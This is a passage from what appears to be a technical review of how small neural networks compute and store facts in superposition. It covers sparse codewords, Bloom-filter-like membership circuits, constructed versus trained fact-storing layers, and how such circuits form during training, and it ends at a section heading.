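The trained readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. No exact inverse exists because 100 features pass through only 50 neurons. The readout and the pseudoinverse, each flattened into a list of numbers, have a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they are identical up to a scale factor. Because most codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse also resembles the transpose of the input weights (the same matrix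 with rows and columns exchanged), which is why the simplified network could use the transpose as its readout.

In the networks that Borobia and colleagues trained with the fourth-power loss, the readout differed from the unscaled pseudoinverse by 73 per cent of the pseudoinverse's size. A readout about 1.7 times as large as the pseudoinverse would explain both this difference and the high cosine similarity. The pseudoinverse alone would return each feature at about half strength, so it would have to be scaled up by roughly the same factor to give a slope of 0.81.

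### Three numbers in place of ten thousand weights

The network has 5,000 input weights and 5,000 readout weights. If codewords explain how it works, we should be able to discard the individual weights and keep only the list of codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced every large input weight with one value, a, and every small one with another, b. They set the readout to c times the pseudoinverse of the resulting input matrix. After fitting a, b and c, they got a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network.

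They then replaced the trained codewords with designed ones. Some designs were random, and others were biregular, meaning that all codewords had the same length and all neurons belonged to the same number of codewords. They also tried reducing the overlaps in each design by repeating a procedure 800,000 times. Each time, it picked two features and one neuron from each feature's codeword, and exchanged the two neurons if this didn't increase the sum of the squared overlaps.

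The table gives the losses relative to the trained network. The designed codewords all have five neurons.

| Codewords and input weights | Readout | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Biregular codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords with reduced overlaps, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Biregular codewords with reduced overlaps, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
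| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, each weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

Even the worst design is far better than the naive solution at 28, so a sparse binary code accounts for nearly all of the advantage. The best design does as well as the trained codewords when both use only two input values. So training didn't need to find a particular set of codewords, just a set with short codewords, balanced neurons and small overlaps.

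Counting pairs of neurons, as for the small circuits packed into a large network, may explain why codewords of five neurons work best. If no two codewords share more than one neuron, 50 neurons allow at most 122 codewords of length five, but only 81 of length six. Five is therefore the longest length at which the codewords for 100 features could all avoid sharing more than one neuron. The trained codewords have an average length of 5.5, close to this limit. Shorter codewords would overlap less often, but each shared neuron would be a larger part of the codeword.

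These substitutions show that the codewords are enough to achieve a low loss, which is stronger evidence than a pattern in a plot of the weights. How training produces the codewords remains open, because the designed networks were never trained.

### The remaining 13 per cent

The trained network still beats every design, even one that uses the trained codewords with two values, so the difference must lie in the individual input weights and the readout.

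Load balancing, in which neurons that appear in more codewords respond less strongly to each feature, is at best part of the explanation for the variation in positive weights. Neurons in more codewords do tend to have smaller positive weights, with a correlation of about -0.82, which accounts for about 67 per cent of the variance. But the weights also vary in a biregular design, where every neuron is in the same number of codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted each weight separately in such a design, the standard deviation was about 0.15 times the mean, compared with 0.17 in the trained network. If differences in load caused two thirds of the variance, equal loads should have reduced the figure to about 0.10.

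The readout is less puzzling. Replacing the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss to 1.15 times its original value, but training a new network whose readout had to be a scaled pseudoinverse from the start gave a loss only 1.05 times the original. Most of the increase after the replacement therefore occurs because the input weights had adapted to a slightly different readout. Gibson found similar codes in a network trained on a different task, where much the same details remain unexplained.

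### Resemblance to the hand-built codes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to be an empirical instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but they call the match suggestive rather than exact. In both, each feature connects to a small, fairly arbitrary set of neurons, and a linear readout combines their activations.

The all-pairs AND layer, however, relies on the neurons that two inputs share. In the elementwise ReLU task, each output depends on only one input, so shared neurons only cause interference, and reducing the overlaps improves the designed codes. This difference may also help explain why Newgas's networks, which did need to combine pairs of inputs, learned dense weights instead.

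Shi and colleagues add that the trained network has one layer, continuous inputs and no correction layers. The network is evidence that gradient descent can find a sparse code, but the guarantees Hänni and colleagues proved for Boolean inputs don't apply to it.

### Other sizes and embeddings

Restoring Braun and colleagues' 1,000-dimensional embedding, without a residual connection, barely changed the solution found with the fourth-power loss. Codewords had five to seven neurons, the readout had a cosine of 0.996, and the fitted values of a, b and c were within 1 per cent of those without the embedding. The codeword test succeeded for 99.9 per cent of pairs.

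Compressing the inputs into 50 dimensions made the error less even across features, raising its standard deviation to 0.20 times the mean, still far below the naive solution's 0.999. In a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the ratio was 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only how evenly the error was spread in these two networks, not whether the networks used codewords. Both networks had two features per neuron, like the original.

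### An independent test of the geometry

Borobia and colleagues, who work in Valencia and had no part in the earlier experiments, trained the same kind of network with both losses and examined its input weights. Their diagnostic gives each feature a leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the feature's direction stands apart from the others. If wᵢ is the list of feature i's weights to the neurons and W is the full matrix of input weights, then

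hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

The leverages always add up to the number of neurons, so with 100 features and 50 neurons they average 1/2. Suppose a linear readout of the neurons' inputs, before the ReLUs, has to report feature i at full strength. The smallest total squared interference it can receive from the other features, each at the value 1, is

1/hᵢ - 1

This is 1 when the leverage is 1/2, 0.01 when the leverage is 0.99, and 99 when the leverage is 0.01. The average over all features is lowest when every leverage is equal, and it then equals the lower limit set by the rank bound. The table gives results for networks with 50 neurons and p = 0.01.

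| Input weights | Range of leverages | Interference relative to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fourth-power loss | 0.48 to 0.52 | 1.0006 |
| Trained with squared error | 0.009 to 0.994 | 19.0 |
| Random | 0.39 to 0.63 | 1.017 |

The diagnostic clearly separates the two trained networks without using the loss or any information about codewords. The range for squared error is what the naive solution should produce, since features with their own neuron have a leverage near 1 and ignored features have a leverage near 0. In a related test, the squared-error network's outputs correctly identified a single active feature only 49 per cent of the time, as expected if it ignores half of the features. The contrast between the losses also held in networks with up to 400 neurons, with four features per neuron, and at p = 0.02.

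Random weights come almost as close to the floor as weights trained with the fourth-power loss. Borobia and colleagues therefore warn that low interference of this kind isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. If every neuron encodes two features with equal weights, all leverages are 1/2 and the code reaches the floor exactly, but no readout can distinguish the two features on a neuron. With one active input, the lowest fourth-power loss such a network can reach is a quarter of the naive solution's, which is still far above the trained network's loss.

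They also calculated how many features can be active at once while some linear rule applied before the ReLUs can still reliably detect each feature. With 50 neurons, the limit is four active features after training with the fourth-power loss and three with random weights. With 400 neurons, the limits are ten and eight. At both sizes, random weights provide most of the trained network's capacity.

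The diagnostic also can't establish that a network computes ReLUs. Its test inputs are all 0 or 1, where ReLU(x) equals x, so the task reduces to storing the inputs and reading them back. Borobia and colleagues report that the network trained with squared error behaves almost linearly, because its ReLUs set only 4.6 per cent of the neurons' inputs to zero, but a naive network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly would also look linear on these test inputs, since its neurons would never receive a negative number. The evidence for nonlinear computation comes instead from the response to single inputs, where the network trained with the fourth-power loss follows a scaled-down ReLU for all 100 features.

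## Networks trained to give discrete answers

The networks trained on elementwise ReLUs had to output accurate numbers, so even small interference added to their loss. A network that only has to pick a token or label succeeds whenever the right one gets the highest score. Interference then matters only if it changes which answer scores highest, so circuits that would do badly on a numerical loss can work well.

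### A set stored as a union

Gibson trained a small ReLU network to identify the members of a set. The input represents s tokens (words or parts of words) drawn at random from a vocabulary of m, each with a random positive weight. The output should give each of these tokens a probability of 1/s, whatever its weight, and every other token 0. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the network's residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens have to share dimensions.

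Language models face a similar problem at their output. A linear map turns a vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the vector has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, the model cannot produce some probability distributions. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output map allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. Their proof finds a suitable vector by solving a different set of equations for each set of tokens. Gibson thought a network was unlikely to learn that calculation, so trained one to see what it would do instead.

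The result resembled a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording a set in little memory. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible item has a fixed selection of positions in the row, and adding the item to the set changes the bits at those positions to 1. An item passes the membership test if all its bits are 1. Items in the set always pass, so there are no false negatives, but there can be false positives, because other items may have changed all the bits of an item that isn't in the set.

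A network can do the same with codewords. In this example, the residual stream has 12 coordinates and each codeword uses three of them. Token A is active with weight 1 and token B with weight 3. The residual stream starts as the weighted sum of their codewords, so coordinates 1 and 7 are 1, coordinates 9 and 12 are 3, and coordinate 4, which both codewords use, is 4.

The hidden layer caps these values. If a neuron receives the value z of one coordinate with a bias of -1, and the network subtracts the neuron's output from the residual stream, the coordinate becomes

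z - ReLU(z - 1)

This function equals z when z is at most 1, and 1 when z is larger. If every active token has a weight of at least 1, every coordinate in either codeword is 1 and every other coordinate is 0. The stream then contains the union of the codewords and no longer depends on the weights. The readout sums the coordinates in each token's codeword. In the table, each unit of the capped score adds 5 to the logit.

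| Token | Codeword | Score without the cap | Score with the cap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (active) | 1, 4, 7 | 6 | 3 | 33.3% |
| B (active) | 4, 9, 12 | 10 | 3 | 33.3% |
| C | 1, 9, 12 | 7 | 3 | 33.3% |
| D | 4, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.2% |
| E | 2, 7, 11 | 1 | 1 | below 0.01% |

Token C is a false positive, because A and B together fill every position in its codeword. C gets an equal share of the probability, so A and B each get a third instead of a half. Token D is a near miss, with two of its three positions filled. Without the cap, both C and D would score higher than A, which is in the set.

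### The trained network

Gibson trained a network with one hidden layer and a residual connection on freshly drawn sets, minimising the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained weights from tokens to neurons fall into two clusters, one of them positive. Each token therefore has a codeword, the neurons to which it has a positive weight, and these codewords look random.

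The weights from neurons to output tokens also fall into two clusters. A neuron has a negative weight to a token's output exactly when that token has a positive weight to the neuron. The construction predicts this because the cap subtracts each neuron's excess from the tokens that use it.

Gibson also translated the residual stream before and after the hidden layer into one coordinate per neuron. Before the layer, the coordinates in the union varied widely, in clusters that seemed to correspond to how many codewords overlapped there. After the layer, they lay in a narrow range. In every input Gibson tried, the coordinates outside the union were clearly distinct from those inside.

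The network's mistakes are the best evidence for this account, because a Bloom filter makes a specific kind of mistake. On most random sets, the network split nearly all the probability almost equally among the right tokens. On a small, separate group of sets, it gave them noticeably less. In the example from this group that Gibson shows in detail, the union contained the codeword of one extra token, and that token got about the same probability as the right ones. The union contained all but one position of several other tokens' codewords, and those tokens got smaller, similar probabilities. If the errors had some other cause, there would be no reason for a token's probability to depend on how many positions it lacked.

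Some of the network's accuracy remains unexplained. The positive weights vary in size, whereas the construction gives them all the same value. Gibson estimated how much each token's own codeword adds to its logit and found the totals roughly equal across tokens, but not equal enough to account for such even probabilities. The estimate leaves out contributions from outside the codeword, which may even out the logits. The spread in the totals is still small compared with the drop in a logit when one position is missing, which is enough to explain why false positives are rare.

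Gibson then trained a network on a harder task, in which the tokens in the set should have specified, unequal probabilities. It learned the same kind of hidden layer. This is consistent with the union excluding the wrong tokens and small adjustments to the logits setting the relative probabilities of the right ones.

### Rare large errors instead of constant small ones

If d coordinates hold s codewords of length k, the standard formula for the chance that a given inactive token is a false positive is approximately

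(1 - e^(-sk/d))^k

The part in brackets is the fraction of coordinates in the union. The chance is lowest when this fraction is about half, which happens when k is about 0.7d/s.

With 1,000 tokens, five of them active, 100 coordinates and codewords of length 14, each inactive token has about a one in 15,000 chance of being a false positive. With 995 inactive tokens, about one set in 15 has a false positive. Doubling both the number of coordinates and the length of the codewords lowers the rate to about one set in 200,000. Doubling the number of coordinates would reduce the typical interference between random directions, about 1/√d, only from 0.1 to 0.07.

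Softmax makes the difference more important. For the 995 inactive tokens to have a combined probability of about 1 per cent, their logits have to be about 10 below those of the active tokens. If a readout gave 1 for active tokens and 0 for inactive ones, the network would have to multiply it by 10, which would also multiply any interference by 10. Two active tokens with readings of 0.9 and 1.1 would then have logits 2 apart, making one seven times as probable as the other. In the Bloom filter construction, the active tokens have exactly equal logits, so they stay equally probable whatever number the network multiplies them by.

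A Bloom filter also works for sets somewhat larger than the size that best suits its codewords. Gibson's network still gave roughly equal probabilities when the input had more tokens than in training. In the 100-coordinate example, six active tokens would produce about 0.4 false positives on average, and eight would produce about four.

The circuit would fail the test that Hänni and colleagues use for computation in superposition. It does compute m nonlinear functions with d neurons, since each output should be the same for any positive weight on its token and lower when the weight is 0. But Hänni and colleagues also require a linear readout that stays close to 0 for every inactive token. In the example, the union contains about half of an average inactive token's codeword. Even if the readout were rescaled to give 0 for half a codeword and 1 for a whole one, it would give 0.86 for a near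 miss, which has 13 of its 14 positions filled, and each set would have about one near miss. The circuit works because softmax is nonlinear and can turn the gap between 13 and 14 filled positions into a large difference in probability.

Overlap between active codewords usually causes interference, as in the network trained on elementwise ReLUs with a fourth-power loss. In a Bloom filter it helps, because overlapping codewords have a smaller union, which is less likely to contain another token's codeword. Five codewords of 14 coordinates each fill 70 of the 100 coordinates if they don't overlap, and the union then contains about four other tokens' codewords on average. With the typical union of 53 coordinates, the average is 0.05, and with 40 it is 0.0005. This works because the cap removes the excess where codewords add up. The codewords as a whole still need to be spread out, because tokens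 with nearly the same codeword would often be mistaken for each other.

Gibson doesn't claim that language models use Bloom filters to choose their output. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports similar behaviour in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. It identifies heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models that act as membership filters, with miss rates below 1 per cent on natural text. Two of them had false-positive rates of at most 4 per cent with up to 180 distinct tokens. Other mechanisms can also produce this pattern of errors. The evidence for codewords in Gibson's network is stronger because they are directly visible in the weights.

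### Six neurons that vote on names

A different network was trained to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Its input is a first name and a last name, each with its own coordinate, and its output should indicate whether the two belong to the same athlete. For example, "Peyton Manning" is a valid pair, but "Peyton Ruth" is not.

The 2026 paper that introduced this task first gives a hand-built solution with six neurons. Every athlete has a codeword of three neurons, and the athlete's first and last names each connect to all three with weight 1. Each neuron has a bias of -1, so it activates only when both names connect to it. The output adds up the activations and subtracts 2.5.

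| Input | Neurons of the first name | Neurons of the last name | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | -0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | none | -2.5 |

Each codeword represents an athlete's number in binary. Neurons 1 to 3 stand for the number's three digits being 1, and neurons 4 to 6 for the same digits being 0. Any two athletes' numbers differ in at least one digit, so their codewords share at most two neurons, and a false pair can't reach the threshold. Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit, which takes two more neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12.

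Adler and Shavit use the same kind of code for a chosen list of ANDs, but this one is much smaller because exactly one first name and one last name are active at a time.

### Two neurons that cancel

A six-neuron network that the researchers trained on the task only partly used this mechanism. A couple of neurons provided evidence for the valid pairs, as in the design. Others formed pairs that provided evidence against the invalid ones, which the researchers had not expected.

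A pair of neurons of this kind assigns each first name a different number and the matching last name the negative of that number. One neuron computes ReLU(t), where t is the sum of the two numbers, and the other computes ReLU(-t). For a valid name, t is 0, so both activations are 0. For an invalid name, exactly one activation is positive. If the output is 0.5 minus both activations, it is positive only for valid names.

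| Input | Sum t | ReLU(t) | ReLU(-t) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 - 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Manning | 2 - 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 - 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 1 - 3 = -2 | 0 | 2 | -1.5 |

The negative neurons in the formula network of Adler and colleagues used a similar trick, giving opposite weights to the two variables of a clause. Here the trick is enough to solve the whole task, so two neurons can recognise any number of names if no first or last name belongs to more than one pair. If the list contained Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, the numbers for Phelps and Jordan would have to be equal, and the network would also accept DeAndre Phelps.

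The method saves neurons by storing more information in each weight. If each of 1,000 names gets its own number between -1 and 1, neighbouring numbers are only about 0.002 apart. Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of bits per weight in their counting argument to exclude this sort of solution.

The two-neuron method is possible because the network gives only a single yes-or-no output. Both neurons are inactive for every valid name, so a later layer couldn't tell Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. In the six-neuron design, the active neurons identify the athlete, and a network that also had to give the athlete's sport would need similar neurons. A network that recognises more facts than it has neurons therefore isn't necessarily using shared codewords.

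The neurons used leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through. Training reliably found the two-neuron solution if the neurons' scores started out negative. From other starting values, escaping poorer solutions required either a learning rate that changed sharply during training or the noise of training on small random batches.

The order of the numbers may be an obstacle, because the first names have to lie along the line in the opposite order to their last names. If two first names start in the wrong order, their numbers have to pass each other, and the network can't tell the two names apart while their numbers are equal. If this increased the loss, gradient descent wouldn't move the numbers past each other, but random noise could.

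To test how stable the solution was, the researchers added random noise to every weight in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10 per cent was enough to cause mistakes, but further training restored perfect accuracy. Recovery became harder as the noise increased. If the eight first names have the numbers 1 to 4 and -1 to -4, noise of 10 per cent changes the sum for the outermost pair by about 0.6, enough to cause a mistake because the threshold allows only 0.5. With more names, the numbers would be closer together, so smaller amounts of noise would cause mistakes.

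### Labels for pairs of tokens

A third group of networks had to give one of many labels for each pair of tokens. The labels were assigned at random, for example label 5 for token 12 followed by token 80, so the networks had no rule to learn and could only memorise them. A network's answer was the label with the highest logit.

This 2026 experiment compared a one-layer transformer with versions that had different parts removed. The hidden layer of neurons made the most difference, increasing the number of facts learned by 60 to 373 per cent. Learned attention did not help combine the two tokens. Networks that gave both tokens a fixed, equal share of attention learned up to 39 per cent more facts than networks that learned how to divide it, even though learned attention can imitate a fixed share. The counts therefore depend on what training finds and may be well below what the networks could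 store.

The simplest version has only a weight from each token in each position to every neuron, a ReLU, and a linear readout. In both this version and the full transformer, the number of facts learned grew roughly as the square of the width, in proportion to the number of weights. The researchers then challenged others to match the trained networks without gradient descent, and made the first attempt themselves.

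Even a network with as many neurons as labels can't compute each label with a single neuron. Suppose the pairs (A, x) and (B, y) have a label, but (A, y) and (B, x) don't. A neuron's input for a pair is the sum of two weights, one for each member, so its inputs for the first two pairs have the same total as its inputs for the other two. No threshold can therefore separate the first two pairs from the others. Each label requires several neurons, and when there are fewer neurons than labels, the labels have to share them.

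The hand-coded network gives each label a codeword and sets the input weights so that all of the codeword's neurons are inactive when that label is correct. Each neuron has a weight of -1 to each label whose codeword includes it. The correct label therefore has a logit of 0, and a wrong label has a negative logit if any of its neurons is active.

The mechanism amounts to a Bloom filter with the roles of active and silent neurons exchanged. The correct label always passes the test, and the network can go wrong only if all the neurons of another label are also silent. Using silence also avoids the need for a cap, because the ReLU maps every negative input to 0.

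For each neuron, the procedure lists the facts whose labels use it. It gives a weight of -1 to the tokens that occur most often in that list, and 0 to both tokens of any fact that this leaves out. All other tokens get 1. If a neuron has to be silent for (A, x), (A, y), (B, x) and (C, z), the weights could be -1 for A and x, 0 for C and z, and 1 for B and y. The neuron's input is then:

| First token | x | y | z |
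|---|---|---|---|
| A | -2 | 0 | -1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | -1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron is silent for all four facts, as intended, but also for (A, z) and (C, x). Each unintended silence makes a wrong label slightly more likely to pass.

### How far the hand-coded network falls short

If the network only has to get 90 per cent of its facts right, the number it can store grows almost as fast with width as in trained networks, with an exponent of 1.93 compared with 1.97. But trained networks of the same size store about 9.7 times as many facts. If every fact has to be right, that ratio reaches about 27 and keeps growing with width. A Bloom filter has this weakness because a few coincidences are enough to prevent a perfect score.

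A hybrid with hand-coded input weights and a trained readout clearly outperformed a network with random input weights and a trained readout. A fully trained network stored about 3.5 times as many facts as the hybrid at both levels of accuracy. The hand-coded input weights are therefore useful, and the simple readout causes the failure to keep pace at perfect accuracy.

Trained weights look different from hand-coded ones. Trained networks seem to mark a label by which neurons are active instead of which are silent. In a network trained on only as many facts as the hand-coded one could hold, the input weights formed three clusters, one near zero and one on either side of it. When the network was trained on as many facts as it could learn, the weights spread out and the clusters largely merged, so clean codewords may be typical of networks with spare capacity.

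A very different construction stores far more, but needs one more neuron than there are possible tokens in each position. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token then sets the activation of the first token's neuron to the number of the correct label. With 100 possible tokens in each position, 101 neurons can store a label for all 10,000 pairs. If the activation is a, a logit of ca - c²/2 for label c is highest when c equals a. For a = 3, labels 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4. Like the two-neuron solution for names, this construction stores information in the exact value of a number. The researchers doubt that training would find it.

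### Layers built as Hebbian memories

Work on language models has produced better constructions for a related task. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) constructs layers that store facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". Each fact links a key vector (France) to a value vector (Paris). A layer stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger inner product with the correct value than with any other value.

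A Hebbian memory is the simplest way to store facts in a matrix. The matrix is a sum of one term per fact. Given a query, it returns the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query. The correct value's key has an overlap of 1 with the query, and the other keys have smaller overlaps, which cause interference.

Garcia and colleagues reduce the interference by using the square of each overlap, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 while 1 stays the same. Their neurons don't use ReLUs. Each takes two random weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together, and averaging over many neurons estimates the squared overlap. The readout is again a sum of one term per fact:

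φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)  and  output = Bφ(x), where B is the sum of vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ over all facts

Here A and G are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact i. With d neurons, F facts and random vectors of r dimensions, the margin by which the right value wins is at least

1 - C√(F log F/(dr))

for some constant C. The layer works if this is above zero, so the number of parameters has to grow as F log F. By a counting argument like that of Adler and Shavit, no design that must be able to store every possible set of facts can grow more slowly, if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The construction matches this in the number of parameters, but its parameters need more bits as the layer grows, which adds a logarithmic factor to the total.

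A margin just above zero isn't enough inside a transformer, because attention supplies a slightly wrong query. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained layers into a small transformer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and give its value. The layers had to be much wider for the transformer to answer reliably than they had to be to store every fact. If C is 1, a layer with 1,000 neurons and 100-dimensional vectors can store about 10,000 facts with a margin above zero, but only about 3,000 with a margin of 1/2.

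The best version of the construction replaces the random matrices with ones calculated from the keys and values by least squares. The table compares it with the networks for pairs of tokens. The measures differ slightly, but when capacity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters, storing a tenth as many facts is about the same as needing ten times the parameters.

| Construction | Comparison with trained layers |
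|---|---|
| Silent codewords, 90 per cent accuracy | 9.7 times fewer facts |
| Silent codewords, all facts right | about 27 times fewer, and falling further behind |
| Silent codewords with a trained readout | 3.5 times fewer facts |
| Hebbian layer calculated from the facts | 6 to 10 times more parameters |
| The same layer inside a transformer | at most 3 times more parameters |

The gap is probably smaller inside a transformer because the trained layers can't use their full capacity there either. Near their limit, they store many facts with margins so small that noise in the query can change the answer.

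Garcia and colleagues compare their constructions with an older one that needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as their best. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), from the same research group, describes an earlier design that chooses some weights at random and solves linear equations for others. In preliminary tests on pairs of tokens, an adapted version of this design beat both the silent codewords and the hybrid, but stored far fewer facts than trained networks.

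### Where the missing capacity lies

The known constructions explain why capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but not why trained layers hold several times more facts than constructed layers of the same size. Gradient descent must be using a method, or a combination of methods, that nobody has yet described.

In the hybrid, training the readout reduces the shortfall from 9.7 to 3.5, a factor of about 2.8. The remaining 3.5 must come from the input weights, since everything else is trained. Garcia and colleagues claim that any such layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory. The equivalence is exact after correcting for correlations between the neurons, but it takes their input weights as given. It therefore describes how a layer retrieves its facts without explaining how training chose the neurons that make retrieval so efficient.

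A better score wouldn't settle the question either, because an explanation of the trained networks would have to match their weights as well as their capacity. The earlier fact-storing design and the network that writes labels into activations both store facts efficiently, but the researchers who set the challenge think gradient descent is unlikely to learn anything like them.

Rounding the weights to a few values, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did for the elementwise ReLU network, could narrow the search for the missing method. If a network trained to its limit kept most of its facts after its input weights were rounded to three values, the missing method would be a better way to assign codewords. If it lost most of them, the exact sizes of the weights would also be storing facts, and no code made of a few fixed values could match the trained network.

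## When the circuits form during training

Almost everything known about these circuits comes from fully trained networks. The main exception is the work on Boolean formulas, in which Adler and colleagues also counted codeword patterns in the weights while a network was training. The codewords formed within two passes through the training data, well before the network became accurate.

### Codewords within two epochs

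The network had 32 inputs and 32 neurons, and its formula had four clauses of four variables each. Adler and colleagues followed the network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the counts over ten runs. They divided each of the first three epochs into five parts to see the start of training in more detail.

They counted the same sign patterns as in the finished networks, such as 4P (four positive weights to a clause's variables) and 3N1P (three negative and one positive), separately for neurons with positive and negative output weights. With 16 neurons of each kind and random signs, the average counts per clause would be one for 4P, four for 3N1P and six for 2P2N. The initial counts were close to these values.

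| Stage | Positive neurons | Negative neurons | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First epoch | 4P rises quickly, other patterns decline | 2P2N gets off to a fast start | High |
| End of second epoch | 4P stops rising | 2P2N starts to give way to 3N1P | About 55% |
| Later epochs | Little change | 3N1P replaces much of 2P2N | Falls to almost zero |

The figure of 55 per cent is puzzling because half of the training inputs are true, so a network that always gave the same answer would be wrong only 50 per cent of the time. The plotted quantity may be the cross-entropy loss, which is 0.69 for a network that gives every input a probability of one half. A value of 0.55 would then mean that the loss had fallen by about a fifth when the 4P count levelled off.

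Adler and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds the positive codewords easily and that the error disappears only after the negative neurons reorganise. The order of events supports this, but counting signs can't detect a codeword getting stronger, so some of the later improvement could come from the positive neurons. Freezing their input weights after the second epoch and training the rest would show how much they contribute.

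This network had 32 neurons for only four clauses. Codewords might form more slowly or in a different order in a layer with more functions than neurons.

### Clues from single variables and pairs

The training data help to explain the order of events. A true input contains a whole clause and up to two extra variables. A false input contains three of a clause's four variables and one to three extra ones. If the clauses have no variables in common, the approximate frequencies are:

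| Active variables | True inputs | False inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A given variable from a clause | 28% | 24% |
| A given variable outside every clause | 4% | 7% |
| A given pair from the same clause | 25% | 13% |
| A given pair from different clauses | 2% | 3% |

Variables from clauses are slightly more common in true inputs, so raising all their weights on positive neurons reduces the loss. This would increase the 4P count even if the weights did not yet reflect which variables share a clause. It would also increase 3P1N at first. If each weight had a 70 per cent chance of being positive, 3P1N would occur on 41 per cent of neurons instead of 25 per cent. But 3P1N declined on the positive neurons, which suggests that the weights within a clause were changing together.

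Pairs of variables provide a stronger clue to whether the formula is true. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only on inputs that activate the neuron. If a positive neuron already has a large weight to one variable, many of those inputs contain that variable. Another variable from the same clause is then evidence that the formula is true, so its weight increases too. On a negative neuron, the same evidence lowers the second variable's weight. Positive neurons therefore tend to develop weights with matching signs within a clause, and negative neurons tend to develop weights with opposite signs.

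Of the possible sign patterns for four weights, 2P2N has the most pairs with opposite signs, four out of six, while 3N1P has three. This could be why 2P2N does well early on. But 3N1P is better at detecting an incomplete clause. Adler and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights -1, -1, -1 and 2 and a bias of 1. It outputs 0 when all four variables are active and 1 when exactly one of the three with negative weights is missing. A 2P2N neuron with weights 1, 1, -1 and -1 and no bias detects only two of the four possible omissions.

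These pushes can also produce shared neurons. Variables from one clause reinforce each other in any neuron where their initial weights are suitable, even if another clause is using the same neuron. Overlapping codewords would then be the normal result of early training, and separating them would require some later pressure. This explains the overlap more specifically than the large number of possible overlapping codes does, but Adler and colleagues didn't record the individual weight updates needed to test it.

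### Progress before the loss falls

An AND is relatively easy to find because each of its inputs is informative on its own. If inputs are 1 or -1 with equal probability,

x₁ AND x₂ = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4

where the AND is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The exclusive OR depends only on the product x₁x₂, so neither input alone is any help in predicting it. A parity function extends this to the product of k inputs, and is called sparse when k is much smaller than the total number of inputs.

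A neuron can still start to learn a parity because its random initial weights make it respond slightly more often to some combinations of inputs than to others. The update to a relevant input's weight depends on how the neuron responds to the combination of the other k - 1 relevant inputs. For an irrelevant input, the update depends on a combination of k + 1 inputs. As a rough illustration, suppose each input in the combination multiplies the effect by 0.1. With k = 4, the updates are about 0.001 for relevant inputs and 0.00001 for irrelevant ones. The relevant weights therefore grow faster, even while the network's answers are still almost useless.

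Small initial weights can hide progress even on an easy function. Consider one neuron that computes ReLU(x) for one feature, with equal input and output weights u. Its output has a slope of u², and its squared error when x = 1 is (1 - u²)². Under continuous gradient descent from u = 0.01, with time measured so that a small weight grows by a factor of 2.7 in each unit, the values are:

| Time | Weight u | Slope of the output | Squared error |
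|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

By time 3, the weight has grown twentyfold, but the loss has fallen by only 8 per cent. The loss then drops quickly, although the weight has grown steadily throughout.

If the neuron has positive weights to two features, squared error doesn't favour either one. Both weights grow in the same proportion, provided that only one feature is active at a time and the output weights start equal to the input weights. For example, initial weights of 0.003 and 0.004 become 0.6 and 0.8. The total squared error is then 1, the same as if the neuron reproduced one feature perfectly and had zero weight to the other. The fourth-power loss would be lower with weights to both features, at 0.29 instead of 1.

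This simple model predicts that squared error would leave neurons with mixtures of features that depend on their initial weights. The elementwise ReLU network instead found the naive solution in all ten runs. Something the model leaves out must separate the features, such as inputs with several active features or the optimiser Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size individually.

### Jumps in networks that store features

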